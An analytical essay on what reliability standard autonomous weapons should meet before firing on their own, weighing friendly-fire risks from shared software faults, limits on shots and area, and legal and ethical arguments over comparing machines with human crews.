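Shared orders, false reports and faulty displays can mislead many people at once. Many of the Allied gunners off Sicily in 1943 made the same mistake together. The IFF problem that affected the Gettysburg existed across the fleet, and a shared cause probably also lay behind the loss of three F-15Es over Kuwait. Scharre is therefore too optimistic about people when he argues that mass failure is much less likely with them because "humans tend to be idiosyncratic" and thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make precisely the same mistake.

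People also tend to make mistakes on the same images. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) compared people and models on distorted pictures and found that people's errors overlapped more with other people's than with any model's. The judgments of several soldiers looking at the same blurred thermal image are therefore not fully independent. The result also supports pairing a person with a machine, because they are more likely than two people to be wrong about different images.

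Still, people have more ways than identical machines to break out of a shared mistake. A few people realized that the Gettysburg's targets were friendly. They did not save the jet, but copies of one program, given the same data, would all have reached the same conclusion. The risk of common-mode failure is therefore probably higher for identical machines, though far from zero for people.

CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* (2018) concluded that the problems people commonly worry about with AI weapons posed little real risk of friendly fire or civilian casualties, partly because armed forces use weapons within a larger process. That process provides extra checks, but a weapon that fires without approval or a radio link has fewer of them.

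Machines do have one large advantage in that engineers can correct a software fault in every copy at once. Armies have to retrain people one unit at a time, and new recruits can repeat the old mistakes. Stein and colleagues retrained their detector on pictures with camouflage added by an AI image editor. Its score on camouflaged vehicles rose from 56.8 to 69.9, and a developer could copy that improvement to a whole fleet.

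The correction was only partial. The average score fell from 75.4 to 70.9 for one type of camouflage, which changes how a vehicle appears to several kinds of sensor. That drop could be due to chance, but it illustrates how an update that helps in most conditions might do harm in another. A bad update also reaches every copy. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a fleet of software agents that share an underlying AI model, and finds that adding agents does not dilute the harm from a bad update. Sending an update to a few weapons first would limit this risk, although the others would keep the old fault for longer. Armed forces may also leave a known fault uncorrected, as happened with Patriot's IFF.

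### Adding limits to the average

A reliability standard could cap the losses from a single failure as well as the average error rate. Testers would assume that every copy of the software fails at once and calculate how many friendly vehicles or aircraft the weapons could destroy before someone stopped them. This avoids estimating the probability of a very rare failure, which experts do badly. Scharre cites Richard Feynman's finding that estimates of the chance of losing a space shuttle on a flight ranged from 1 in 100 among engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers.

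The cap should depend on how many losses a force could bear and on what the weapon is for. Basing it on the worst human disaster would be far too lenient, since that would permit an air defense system to destroy 23 friendly planes in one failure, as the gunners off Sicily did.

Limits on shots, time and area are the most direct ways to stay under a cap. The table uses the earlier example of 100 drones with six missiles each. Its figures are for the case where every missile destroys a different friendly vehicle.

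| Limit | Most friendly vehicles lost to a shared flaw |
| --- | --- |
| None | 600 |
| Commanders can stop all the drones within ten minutes | 500 |
| One shot per drone before a person checks the result | 100 |
| The same, with drones sent out ten at a time | 10 |
| The same, in an area with only four friendly vehicles | 4 |

These limits can also lead to deaths by letting enemies through. If each group of ten drones has to wait half an hour for the previous group's results, sending out all 100 takes four and a half hours. An interceptor facing 20 ballistic missiles cannot stop for a review after one shot. There, keeping friendly aircraft out of the area limits losses better than rationing shots does.

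Area limits can also be built into the firing controls. Scharre describes C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds near air bases. It automatically sets a no-fire zone around each friendly aircraft, and a person still approves each target. The zones protect aircraft that the system has identified as friendly, but not one that it has mislabeled as a rocket.

Another useful rule would suspend every copy of a weapon after a suspected false engagement, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices plunge. Regulators introduced these "circuit breakers" after May 2010, when American share prices fell nearly 10 percent within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another. But on a battlefield no one can make the enemy stop too, and an enemy might even fake a friendly-fire report to switch off a defense just before attacking.

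Detecting the error is the harder problem. Scharre notes that the Patriot system had no way to detect that it had shot down a friendly plane. A program's own confidence may not help, because *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that when cloud and sensor noise made models for satellite and aerial images less accurate, their stated confidence also became less reliable.

Deception can also make errors harder to notice. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tested models against deceptive patches in surroundings that the patches were not designed for. One model's rate of missing the object fell from 56.7 to 4.6 percent, but its total failure rate fell much less. In most of its remaining errors, the model put the object in the wrong place or picked out something else, and other equipment relying on the model could not detect these errors. Some other detectors still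 mostly missed the object.

The signal to suspend should therefore also come from outside the weapon, for example from a friendly unit under fire, an aircraft that disappears, or a sudden rise in the number of shots. Restarting a suspended weapon should take a separate command that nobody could mistake for an order to prepare it, to avoid the confusion that Hawley blames for the F/A-18 shootdown. If jamming blocks the stop order, a sensible default is the HALO Act's rule limiting the weapon to targets already approved.

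Finally, a force could divide the 1,000 weapons into four groups of 250, each running a different program with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a failure shared across the group. The expected loss is still one vehicle. The chance that at least one group fails rises to about 1 in 250, but a failure would nearly always destroy 250 vehicles instead of 1,000, and losing all 1,000 would be very unlikely.

Using several programs to guard against each other's errors works only if they have different faults. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-launch decision program, and their programs failed together far more often than expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 AI-written versions and a million test cases. At least two versions failed together on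 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Many versions made the same geometric mistake, using the wrong circle to decide whether three points fit inside a given radius.

Combining different versions still reduced failures. Single versions failed on an average of 387 cases per million, while groups of three that decided by majority vote failed on an average of 131. The worst single version failed on 10,469 cases per million and the worst group on 419. But if three average versions had failed independently, their majority vote would have been wrong in fewer than one case per million.

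Checking with a different AI model brings a similarly modest gain. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) describes a test in which models had to click on items on a screen. A second run of the same model repeated 64 to 83 percent of the first run's errors. A different model caught 9 of 23 errors by GPT-6.1, while a second run of GPT-6.1 caught 6.

Buying from different companies may not provide enough variety. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, found that models were especially likely to err together when they shared algorithms, training data or an underlying model. Variety may also shrink as software improves, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate language models tend to make similar mistakes.

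*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that some of this overlap may reflect hard cases that any program would get wrong. The friendly losses would be the same either way, but the remedy would differ. Another program may correct a coding mistake, but if an image is too blurred for any program, the weapon needs a better sensor or a rule to hold fire. Testers could look for both problems by running all the programs on the same encounters and examining the cases that several of them get wrong.

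## Whether "better than humans" is the right standard

Testers might show that an autonomous weapon beats human crews on average errors, missed threats and the worst loss from a shared fault. Whether that would be enough to let it fire by itself is a question for ethics and law. The usual argument that it would be enough has three premises:

1. It is better if fewer people die wrongly.
2. In some particular task, testers can show that a machine causes fewer wrongful deaths than people do.
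3. Nothing else about using the machine outweighs those lives.

Some defenders of the "better than humans" standard conclude that a force may use a machine for a task if it does the task better than humans, and others conclude that the force should. Most of these defenders are writing about civilian victims, so some of their arguments change when the victims are friendly soldiers.

### The case for the comparison

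The roboticist Ronald Arkin writes in *Question autonomous systems is not why but how* that the threshold for accepting such weapons should be whether they avoid civilian casualties better than soldiers do. Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, summarize his reasons for thinking machines could. A machine has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can hold fire and gather more information even if the delay gets it destroyed. It can have better sensors and combine information from more sources faster. It doesn't get angry or tired, and it isn't prone to "scenario fulfillment", the error investigators blamed for the downing of Iran Air Flight 655. It could also report violations by the soldiers it works with.

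Trabucco and Heller add evidence from psychology. Gunners expect to see the enemy, so they are more likely to identify an unknown vehicle as hostile. In experiments, people holding a gun were more likely to see guns in other people's hands. They argue that machines would have neither bias. That is too generous to machines, since people can build their expectations into software. They also note that friendly fire caused 24 percent of American deaths in the Gulf War, but that share is a poor measure of how well soldiers identify targets.

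Heller (2025), a professor of international law, gives a more careful version of the argument in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He argues that a force may use an autonomous weapon in a particular combat situation only if the weapon can comply with the law of armed conflict at least as well as soldiers, and that the state that wants to use it must show that it can. He thinks weapons may meet this standard in the air and at sea in the near future, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities. If they never meet it anywhere, he would join the campaign to ban them. Evidence that current software makes mistakes does not refute his argument, because a weapon that makes too many would fail his test.

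Trabucco and Heller argue that if a machine did meet the better-than-human standard, banning it would mean deliberately preferring more deaths to fewer just because people were doing the killing.

Larry Lewis reached a similar position from studying military operations. In a 2018 study for CNA, he urged participants in the UN talks on autonomous weapons to focus less on who fires them and more on the outcome. Governments would compare how often autonomous and ordinary weapons hit people they should not, including friendly forces.

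### Fewer deaths, but different people

Few people would reject the first premise outright, but the total number of deaths doesn't show who dies. Suppose that human crews would kill 20 of a force's 10,000 soldiers by mistake during a campaign, and that an autonomous weapon would kill 10. Six of those 10 would have died with human crews too. No human would have shot the other four, who might, for example, have been standing in the open and waving.

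Ten more soldiers survive with the weapon, so a simple count favors it. Heller asks whether it matters to a dead civilian that the error that killed him was predictable. It doesn't, but it matters to the living, who can try to avoid errors they can predict. Soldiers know roughly how to avoid being shot by their own side, for example by staying in their sector, displaying markers or shouting. If the weapon ignores these signals, they lose a means of protecting themselves.

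The four extra deaths are also harder to accept if they all fall on one group. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 soldiers are allied troops whose vehicles the software does not recognize. With human crews, every soldier had a 0.2 percent chance of dying from friendly fire. The weapon lowers that risk to about 0.06 percent for the other soldiers but raises it to about 0.9 percent for the allies. Although the average risk halves, the allies' risk more than quadruples, which would give them good reason to refuse to serve near the weapon.

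If the risk were spread evenly, each soldier's chance of dying would fall from 0.2 to 0.1 percent. Each would then have reason to choose the weapon, even if some of its mistakes looked disturbing. Strange deaths would attract attention, but the 14 soldiers whom human crews would have killed would not know they had been saved.

The force may not have to choose between the weapon and the crews. An attentive person watching the weapon's video could veto the four shots that no human would take, leaving six deaths instead of ten. The dilemma remains only if there is no time for a veto, there is no working link, or vetoes might let too many enemies through.

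### Whether soldiers have accepted the risk

Unlike civilians, soldiers who volunteer accept some danger, including danger from their own side. The weapon that might hit them by mistake also protects them from the enemy. A commander can therefore reasonably weigh the friendly deaths a weapon causes against those it prevents. Saving ten soldiers with a weapon that kills five more villagers is much harder to justify, because the villagers gain nothing from it.

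Soldiers who accept the dangers of combat have not agreed to be put at risk by their own military's carelessness. A firefighter agrees to enter burning buildings, but not to wear breathing equipment that the fire department knows is faulty. Conscripts did not agree to serve, and even volunteers can't choose which air defense system guards their base.

People cannot consent to a risk they have not been told about. In 2003, for example, Patriot units in different countries did not warn one another about false missile tracks. If a force relies on its soldiers' consent, it should at least tell them and its allies how often the weapon errs and in what conditions. The argument from consent is weaker still for the contractors and aid workers whom the Pentagon includes in its definition of friendly fire.

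Consent can therefore justify weighing friendly lives saved against friendly lives lost, but not a weapon that kills friendly soldiers when an affordable change would have spared them.

### Showing that a machine does better

Bo (2025), a legal scholar, objects to the second premise, arguing that there are no clear benchmarks for human targeting decisions. Heller replies that psychologists have studied how people decide under stress and that armies have extensive statistics on how accurately soldiers shoot.

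For friendly fire, Bo's objection is the more convincing. Shooting statistics don't show whether soldiers aim at the right target. Laboratory studies show that stress and lack of sleep cause mistakes, but not how often a missile crew fires at a friendly jet. Testers could measure that rate, so the objection counts against current claims that autonomous weapons are better than humans, not against the standard itself.

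Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, challenge the accuracy figures cited for machines. Heller cited a 94.78 percent accuracy rate for object recognition, which came from a company's own material. Another figure, of nearly 95 percent for detecting weapons, came from a promotional video for a scanner meant for places such as shopping malls and hotels. Image recognition has improved since these figures appeared, but they were never evidence of how machines would perform on a battlefield. This weakens Heller's forecast that machines will eventually do better than humans, but does not affect his rule that a state must first prove that they do.

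Heller also argues that machines are easier to train, because they can practice in far more situations than soldiers can and because no exercise can give soldiers a realistic fear of death. This is an advantage if the practice resembles the war.

Schwarz and Renic also argue that people and machines are too different to judge by the same standard of effectiveness. This is unconvincing when it comes to counting friendly deaths. Waymo can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers without assuming that its software thinks like a driver.

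They argue more persuasively that we should judge a weapon by how people actually use it. They cite a report that people using Maven could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour. If automation leads a force to attack more often, deaths can rise even while the error rate falls. A lower error rate alone therefore does not establish the second premise, which is about the number of deaths.

This problem also applies to the decision to go to war. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller says the most persuasive objection to these weapons is that replacing soldiers with machines would reduce casualties and so make it easier for democracies to fight. He answers that most weapons developed in the past century have had the same effect. That is a fair reply to anyone who objects only to autonomous weapons, but it does not make the effect harmless. A reliability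 bar can't solve this problem, because a weapon that is safer for the side using it may make war more tempting. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2026), Schwarz wants governments to ask whether their current actions will lead to a more violent future.

### Too low a bar, or too high

*In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* argues that autonomous weapons need only perform better than the average human soldier. This standard may be too low, because some human errors come from bad planning and equipment that a force could improve.

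CNA lists several missed chances to prevent Patriot from shooting down an F/A-18 in 2003, such as setting up return corridors for aircraft and telling higher commanders about the coming launch. If a machine is compared only with crews who lacked such safeguards, the force's failure to provide them makes the machine look better.

Heller doubts that people can improve much, because training rarely removes cognitive biases, especially in combat. He may be right about individuals, but a force can also improve its results through better planning, as happened with civilian casualties in Afghanistan. To be judged fairly, autonomous weapons should therefore be compared with crews who have had the improvements that the same money would buy. If those improvements include return corridors, the weapons should have them too.

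Mary Cummings, the former Navy pilot who wrote the Technology and Society essay, demands that weapons attacking moving targets be much better than people, not just better. Requiring a clear margin gives some protection against a test that happens to favor the machine.

The opposite complaint is that a strict standard lets people die by delaying weapons that would make fewer mistakes. Arkin argues in Communications of the ACM that a preemptive ban would ignore a moral imperative to use technology to reduce soldiers' atrocities and mistakes. The effect of waiting depends on how likely the weapon is to work. Suppose that existing crews kill four friendly aviators in a year of war, and that a new weapon would kill two if it works as its developers expect but twelve if they are wrong. Fielding it a year early would either save two lives or lose eight more, so it would save lives on average only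 if the developers were more than 80 percent likely to be right.

In peacetime, waiting does much less harm, because crews rarely shoot at anything and the software can run silently beside them. In a war with ballistic missiles that people can't stop manually, waiting could lead to far more than two deaths a year.

Pressure to relax the standard is likely either way. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* argues that supporters of a ban have not yet made their case, but predicts that many designs, possibly all for a time, will fail proper tests. It warns that the arms industry and interested militaries may then push for lower requirements.

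### What an error rate leaves out

Ramos, whose platoon fired on the wrong location in 2009, argues that ground combat requires judgment and that AI only computes. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers use context and behavior to work out which. He concludes that AI "structurally cannot replace what a human can do" in close combat.

If judgment protects people in this way, it should measurably reduce wrongful shootings. Ramos is therefore partly predicting that machines would fail a fair comparison on the ground, which testers could check. The argument does not explain why a force should disregard the result if a machine passed. Heller thinks the law of armed conflict depends mostly on things anyone can see, such as a uniform or raised hands, but he accepts that some cases need human judgment, like that of two boys playing with toy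 guns.

Ramos allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace. He is probably right that civilians are easier to avoid there, but friendly forces are not necessarily safe, since all the victims of Patriot friendly fire in 2003 were in aircraft.

A weapon could have a very low error rate and still leave nobody to answer for its mistakes. A program can't take responsibility as Ramos did after his platoon's mistake, when he immediately told his commander that "it was my decision and my responsibility".

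In *Cutting the Cord*, Trsek (2014), a US Air Force officer and former fighter pilot, suggests letting commanders set how closely a target must match the weapon's database before the weapon may fire. Whoever accepted a looser match to get the mission done would be responsible for the extra risk. Schwarz and Renic object that programming a weapon whose exact actions nobody can foresee is not the same as deciding to kill in the moment.

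They are right that the two decisions differ, but a human shooter doesn't guarantee that anyone takes the blame either. Inquiries cleared the crew that shot down the Tornado and the pilots who fired on the Marines at Nasiriyah. A force that uses autonomous weapons could name the officer who approves their settings, area and hours of operation in advance. Cummings would also end American weapons makers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents. A reliability bar would need such rules alongside it, whatever the error rate.

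Arguments from dignity reject the comparison more directly. Heller quotes Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings, who wrote that a machine cannot do justice to the gravity of using force, "even if it may be more accurate than humans". In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow concedes that the case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings is stronger than critics have admitted, but he still considers such targeting wrong because it violates the respect soldiers owe to the humanity of their enemies. Heller answers that a person, not the weapon, has decided to kill, because the weapon carries out targeting rules that people wrote.

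This objection has much less to do with friendly fire. A gunner who mistakes a friend for an enemy has not weighed the value of the friend's life, because he thinks he is shooting at somebody else. His mistake doesn't seem to show the victim more respect than a machine's would. Sparrow objects to deliberately killing enemies by machine, and that objection would remain even if the weapon never hit a friend. It may be a reason to prohibit some weapons, but it doesn't help determine how reliable the others should be.

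Heller writes that Peter Asaro and several other critics make a related argument from compassion, that only a person can choose not to kill. Heller replies that the emotions behind mercy come with others, such as anger, that lead soldiers to kill wrongly. In friendly-fire cases, useful hesitation comes mostly from doubt, and designers can build in some of that hesitation by making a weapon hold fire when the evidence is weak.

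People can also doubt a machine because they know something its designers didn't think to include. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, cites Petrov as the kind of person people imagine when they ask for a human in the loop, but argues that having one does not remove the dangers. Patriot operators were also in the loop when they approved bad launches.

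Soldiers' trust in a weapon depends partly on its error rate, but it also affects how much protection the weapon provides. Troops who fear a weapon, as some pilots feared Patriot in 2003, may avoid the area it is supposed to protect, even if the weapon is safer than a human crew. Publishing honest test results would help build trust. Testers should also watch how friendly units behave near the weapon during exercises, because a weapon they avoid will save fewer lives than you would expect from its error rate.

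### What the law asks

Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to take "all feasible precautions" in choosing their weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimize harm to civilians. That standard depends on what is feasible, not on how the average soldier performs. The United States has not ratified the protocol.

Under this rule, performing better than the average soldier may not be enough. Suppose soldiers attacking a target would be expected to kill ten civilians, an autonomous weapon eight, and a guided missile with a human operator two. If the missile is available and would also achieve the attack's aim, the commander should use it, even though the autonomous weapon would be expected to kill fewer civilians than soldiers would.

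The rule can also favor autonomous weapons. Trabucco and Heller argue that if such a weapon would cause the least harm, a state that has it would be legally required to use it. CNA concludes more cautiously that using it might become an obligation in some circumstances. CNA's view is more convincing, because feasibility depends on whether the weapon is available for a given attack and works in its conditions, which a good test result from elsewhere would not show.

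A weapon must also be able to aim at a lawful target, whatever its average error rate. Wood gives the example of missiles that home in on the strongest radio source they detect. Such a missile works as designed if it destroys a civilian transmitter, and Wood blames the people who used it where civilian transmitters were operating. A Russian drone attack on Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on July 6, 2026, raises a similar issue. Moffett (2026) reports in *Faster, not wiser* that the drones were trained to attack fuel canisters near a petrol station, and that one strayed and killed three civilians running for shelter. Moffett thinks treating all fuel canisters as targets is probably a war crime. Proof that human pilots would have killed more people would not make the practice lawful.

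Obeying the rules does not guarantee a good outcome. CNA cites a 2015 study in which self-driving cars were five times as likely as ordinary cars to be in a crash, though they were never at fault. (Waymo's later record is far better.) Lewis therefore wants armed forces to add the equivalent of defensive driving, such as waiting when possible and looking again for people they may have missed.

The law has no comparable rule for a force's own troops, so "better than humans" is a policy standard for friendly fire that governments can adopt, tighten or replace.

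### Other standards

A hypothetical example shows how much the alternatives can differ. Crews wrongly fire on 5 of every 1,000 friendly vehicles, and an autonomous weapon wrongly fires on 4. A cheap software change would reduce the weapon's figure to 2. The unmodified weapon would wrongly fire on only 1 if a well-trained crew supervised it.

| Standard | Result for the unmodified weapon | Main weakness |
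| --- | --- | --- |
| Better than the average crew | Passes | Rewards a force for having poor crews |
| Fixed ceiling of 3 per 1,000 | Fails | Ignores what the alternative would do |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Fails until the developer makes the change | Leaves room to argue about what is practicable |
| Better than the best human-machine team | Fails, even with the change | May be irrelevant when there is no time to supervise |
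| A different bar for each mission | Passes only in missions with a bar of 4 or more | The force may use the weapon outside its mission |
| Certification | Depends on the certifier's criterion | Still needs one of the other standards |
| Prohibition | Fails | Gives up any lives the weapon would save |

A fixed ceiling has the advantage of not loosening when human performance declines, but it can rule out a machine that makes fewer errors than people or allow one that makes more. For example, a ceiling of 3 errors per 1,000 would prevent a force from replacing crews who err 10 times with a machine that errs 4 times, but would let it replace crews who err once with a machine that errs twice. The ceiling also can't be zero because, as Trsek points out, the only way to have no risk is not to use weapons.

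"As low as reasonably practicable" is an industrial safety standard that requires a company to keep reducing a risk until further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. CNA describes a similar view held by the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who think that states must make the risk from autonomous weapons as low as is feasible with the available technology. They see no moral dilemma in using such weapons if the risk to noncombatants is also lower than the risk from soldiers. Requiring both is a stronger standard than requiring either alone, because a developer whose weapon outperformed soldiers would still have to make inexpensive fixes. Patriot's broad profile for identifying missiles would have been a good candidate for such a fix.

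Bo's argument favors comparing autonomous weapons with the best human-machine team, since she thinks the important question is how armed forces combine people and machines, not which is better. Heller answers that people should stay in the loop only if the weapon can't be trusted, because they may wrongly overrule an accurate one. But even an accurate weapon can make mistakes that a person would catch.

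Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, argues that the Pentagon should define appropriate human judgment for the whole process of an engagement rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating the weapon. The Patriot record supports this, since some of the best chances to save the aircraft came well before the launch. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls for Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions. A legal minimum would be easier to enforce than a comparison of error rates, but a person who approves everything could satisfy it, so it also needs a test of the team.

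Supporters and critics of these weapons come closest to agreeing that the standard should depend on the mission. Lewis recommends starting with missions where targets are easiest to tell apart and moving on only after learning from experience. Trsek proposes using the weapons for air combat and for strikes on fixed targets that planners have already approved, but thinks fighting close to friendly troops may still be too difficult for them. Ramos would rule out autonomous weapons in close ground combat but not at high altitude. It is difficult to keep a weapon within the mission it qualified for, especially when a force is losing and has nothing else to use.

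Limits on where a weapon operates sometimes affect friendly fire more than its software does. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a Ukrainian swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in 2024. Their maker said of the chosen area that "we know everything will be dead". If that is accurate, the drones' friendly-fire rate depends almost entirely on keeping friendly troops out of the area, and comparing their image recognition with a soldier's eyesight would miss the main risk.

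Cummings proposes certification in two layers. Senior people would certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. Separately, industry and the military would have to prove that the weapon can identify and engage the target better than people could, with safeguards against hacking. This makes clear who must supply the evidence, but how strict the certification is depends on the test used, and Cummings's test is itself a comparison with humans.

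A ban avoids the problem of rigged or inadequate tests, and it answers the objection from dignity. Trabucco and Heller report that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wants to ban both weapons without meaningful human control and autonomous weapons that target people, even under human control. They doubt that the states developing these weapons would join such a treaty. Arkin prefers a moratorium to a ban, but he writes in IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robotic Weapons Could Reduce Civilian Casualties* that he is not opposed to removing the weapons if international society decides to.

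A ban also needs a clear boundary. Moffett calls the Zaporizhzhia attack the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians. Sparrow, who supports a ban, doubts in Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026) that the drone was fully autonomous, because people had chosen both the gas station and the kind of object to hit. Sparrow also finds it hard to worry much about modern anti-tank mines, though they choose their targets in a sense, since they can tell a tractor from an armored vehicle. A reliability standard could apply to all of these weapons, whether or not people call them autonomous.

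Governments could also combine the two approaches, prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and setting a reliability bar for those that target missiles and drones. This would address most of the concern about dignity while allowing defenses that react faster than a human crew can. The bar would still need to be strict, because an interceptor designed to hit only missiles can mistake a friendly jet for one.
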